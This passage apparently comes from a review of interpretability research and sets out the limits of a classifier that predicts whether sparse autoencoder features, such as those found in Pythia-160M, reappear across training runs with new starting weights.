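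The first set of labels still requires training several runs. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK autoencoders on one layer of each model, so a different design or layer may need new labels. Their runs also shared one data order, so the classifier predicts only whether a feature would reappear with new starting weights, and its accuracy for a new sample of text is unknown.

On Pythia-160M, about 16% of the features that fired often enough had a match in only one of the two other runs, and Lim and colleagues excluded them from both training and testing. A high AUROC on the remaining features therefore doesn't show how well the scores work on these borderline cases, where a decision is hardest.

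Even a perfect predictor could not recover a feature that the run had failed to learn, such as the interpretable ones that Paulo and Belrose found in some runs and not others. It would also provide no other copies of a feature from which to choose a centrotype or calculate a median. It predicts only whether a similar decoder vector will reappear, not whether that vector would have the same effect on the network's output. Researchers could use the predictor to rank an existing autoencoder's features by how likely they are to reappear, then use their training compute for reruns on the layers where an important conclusion depends on a particular feature.
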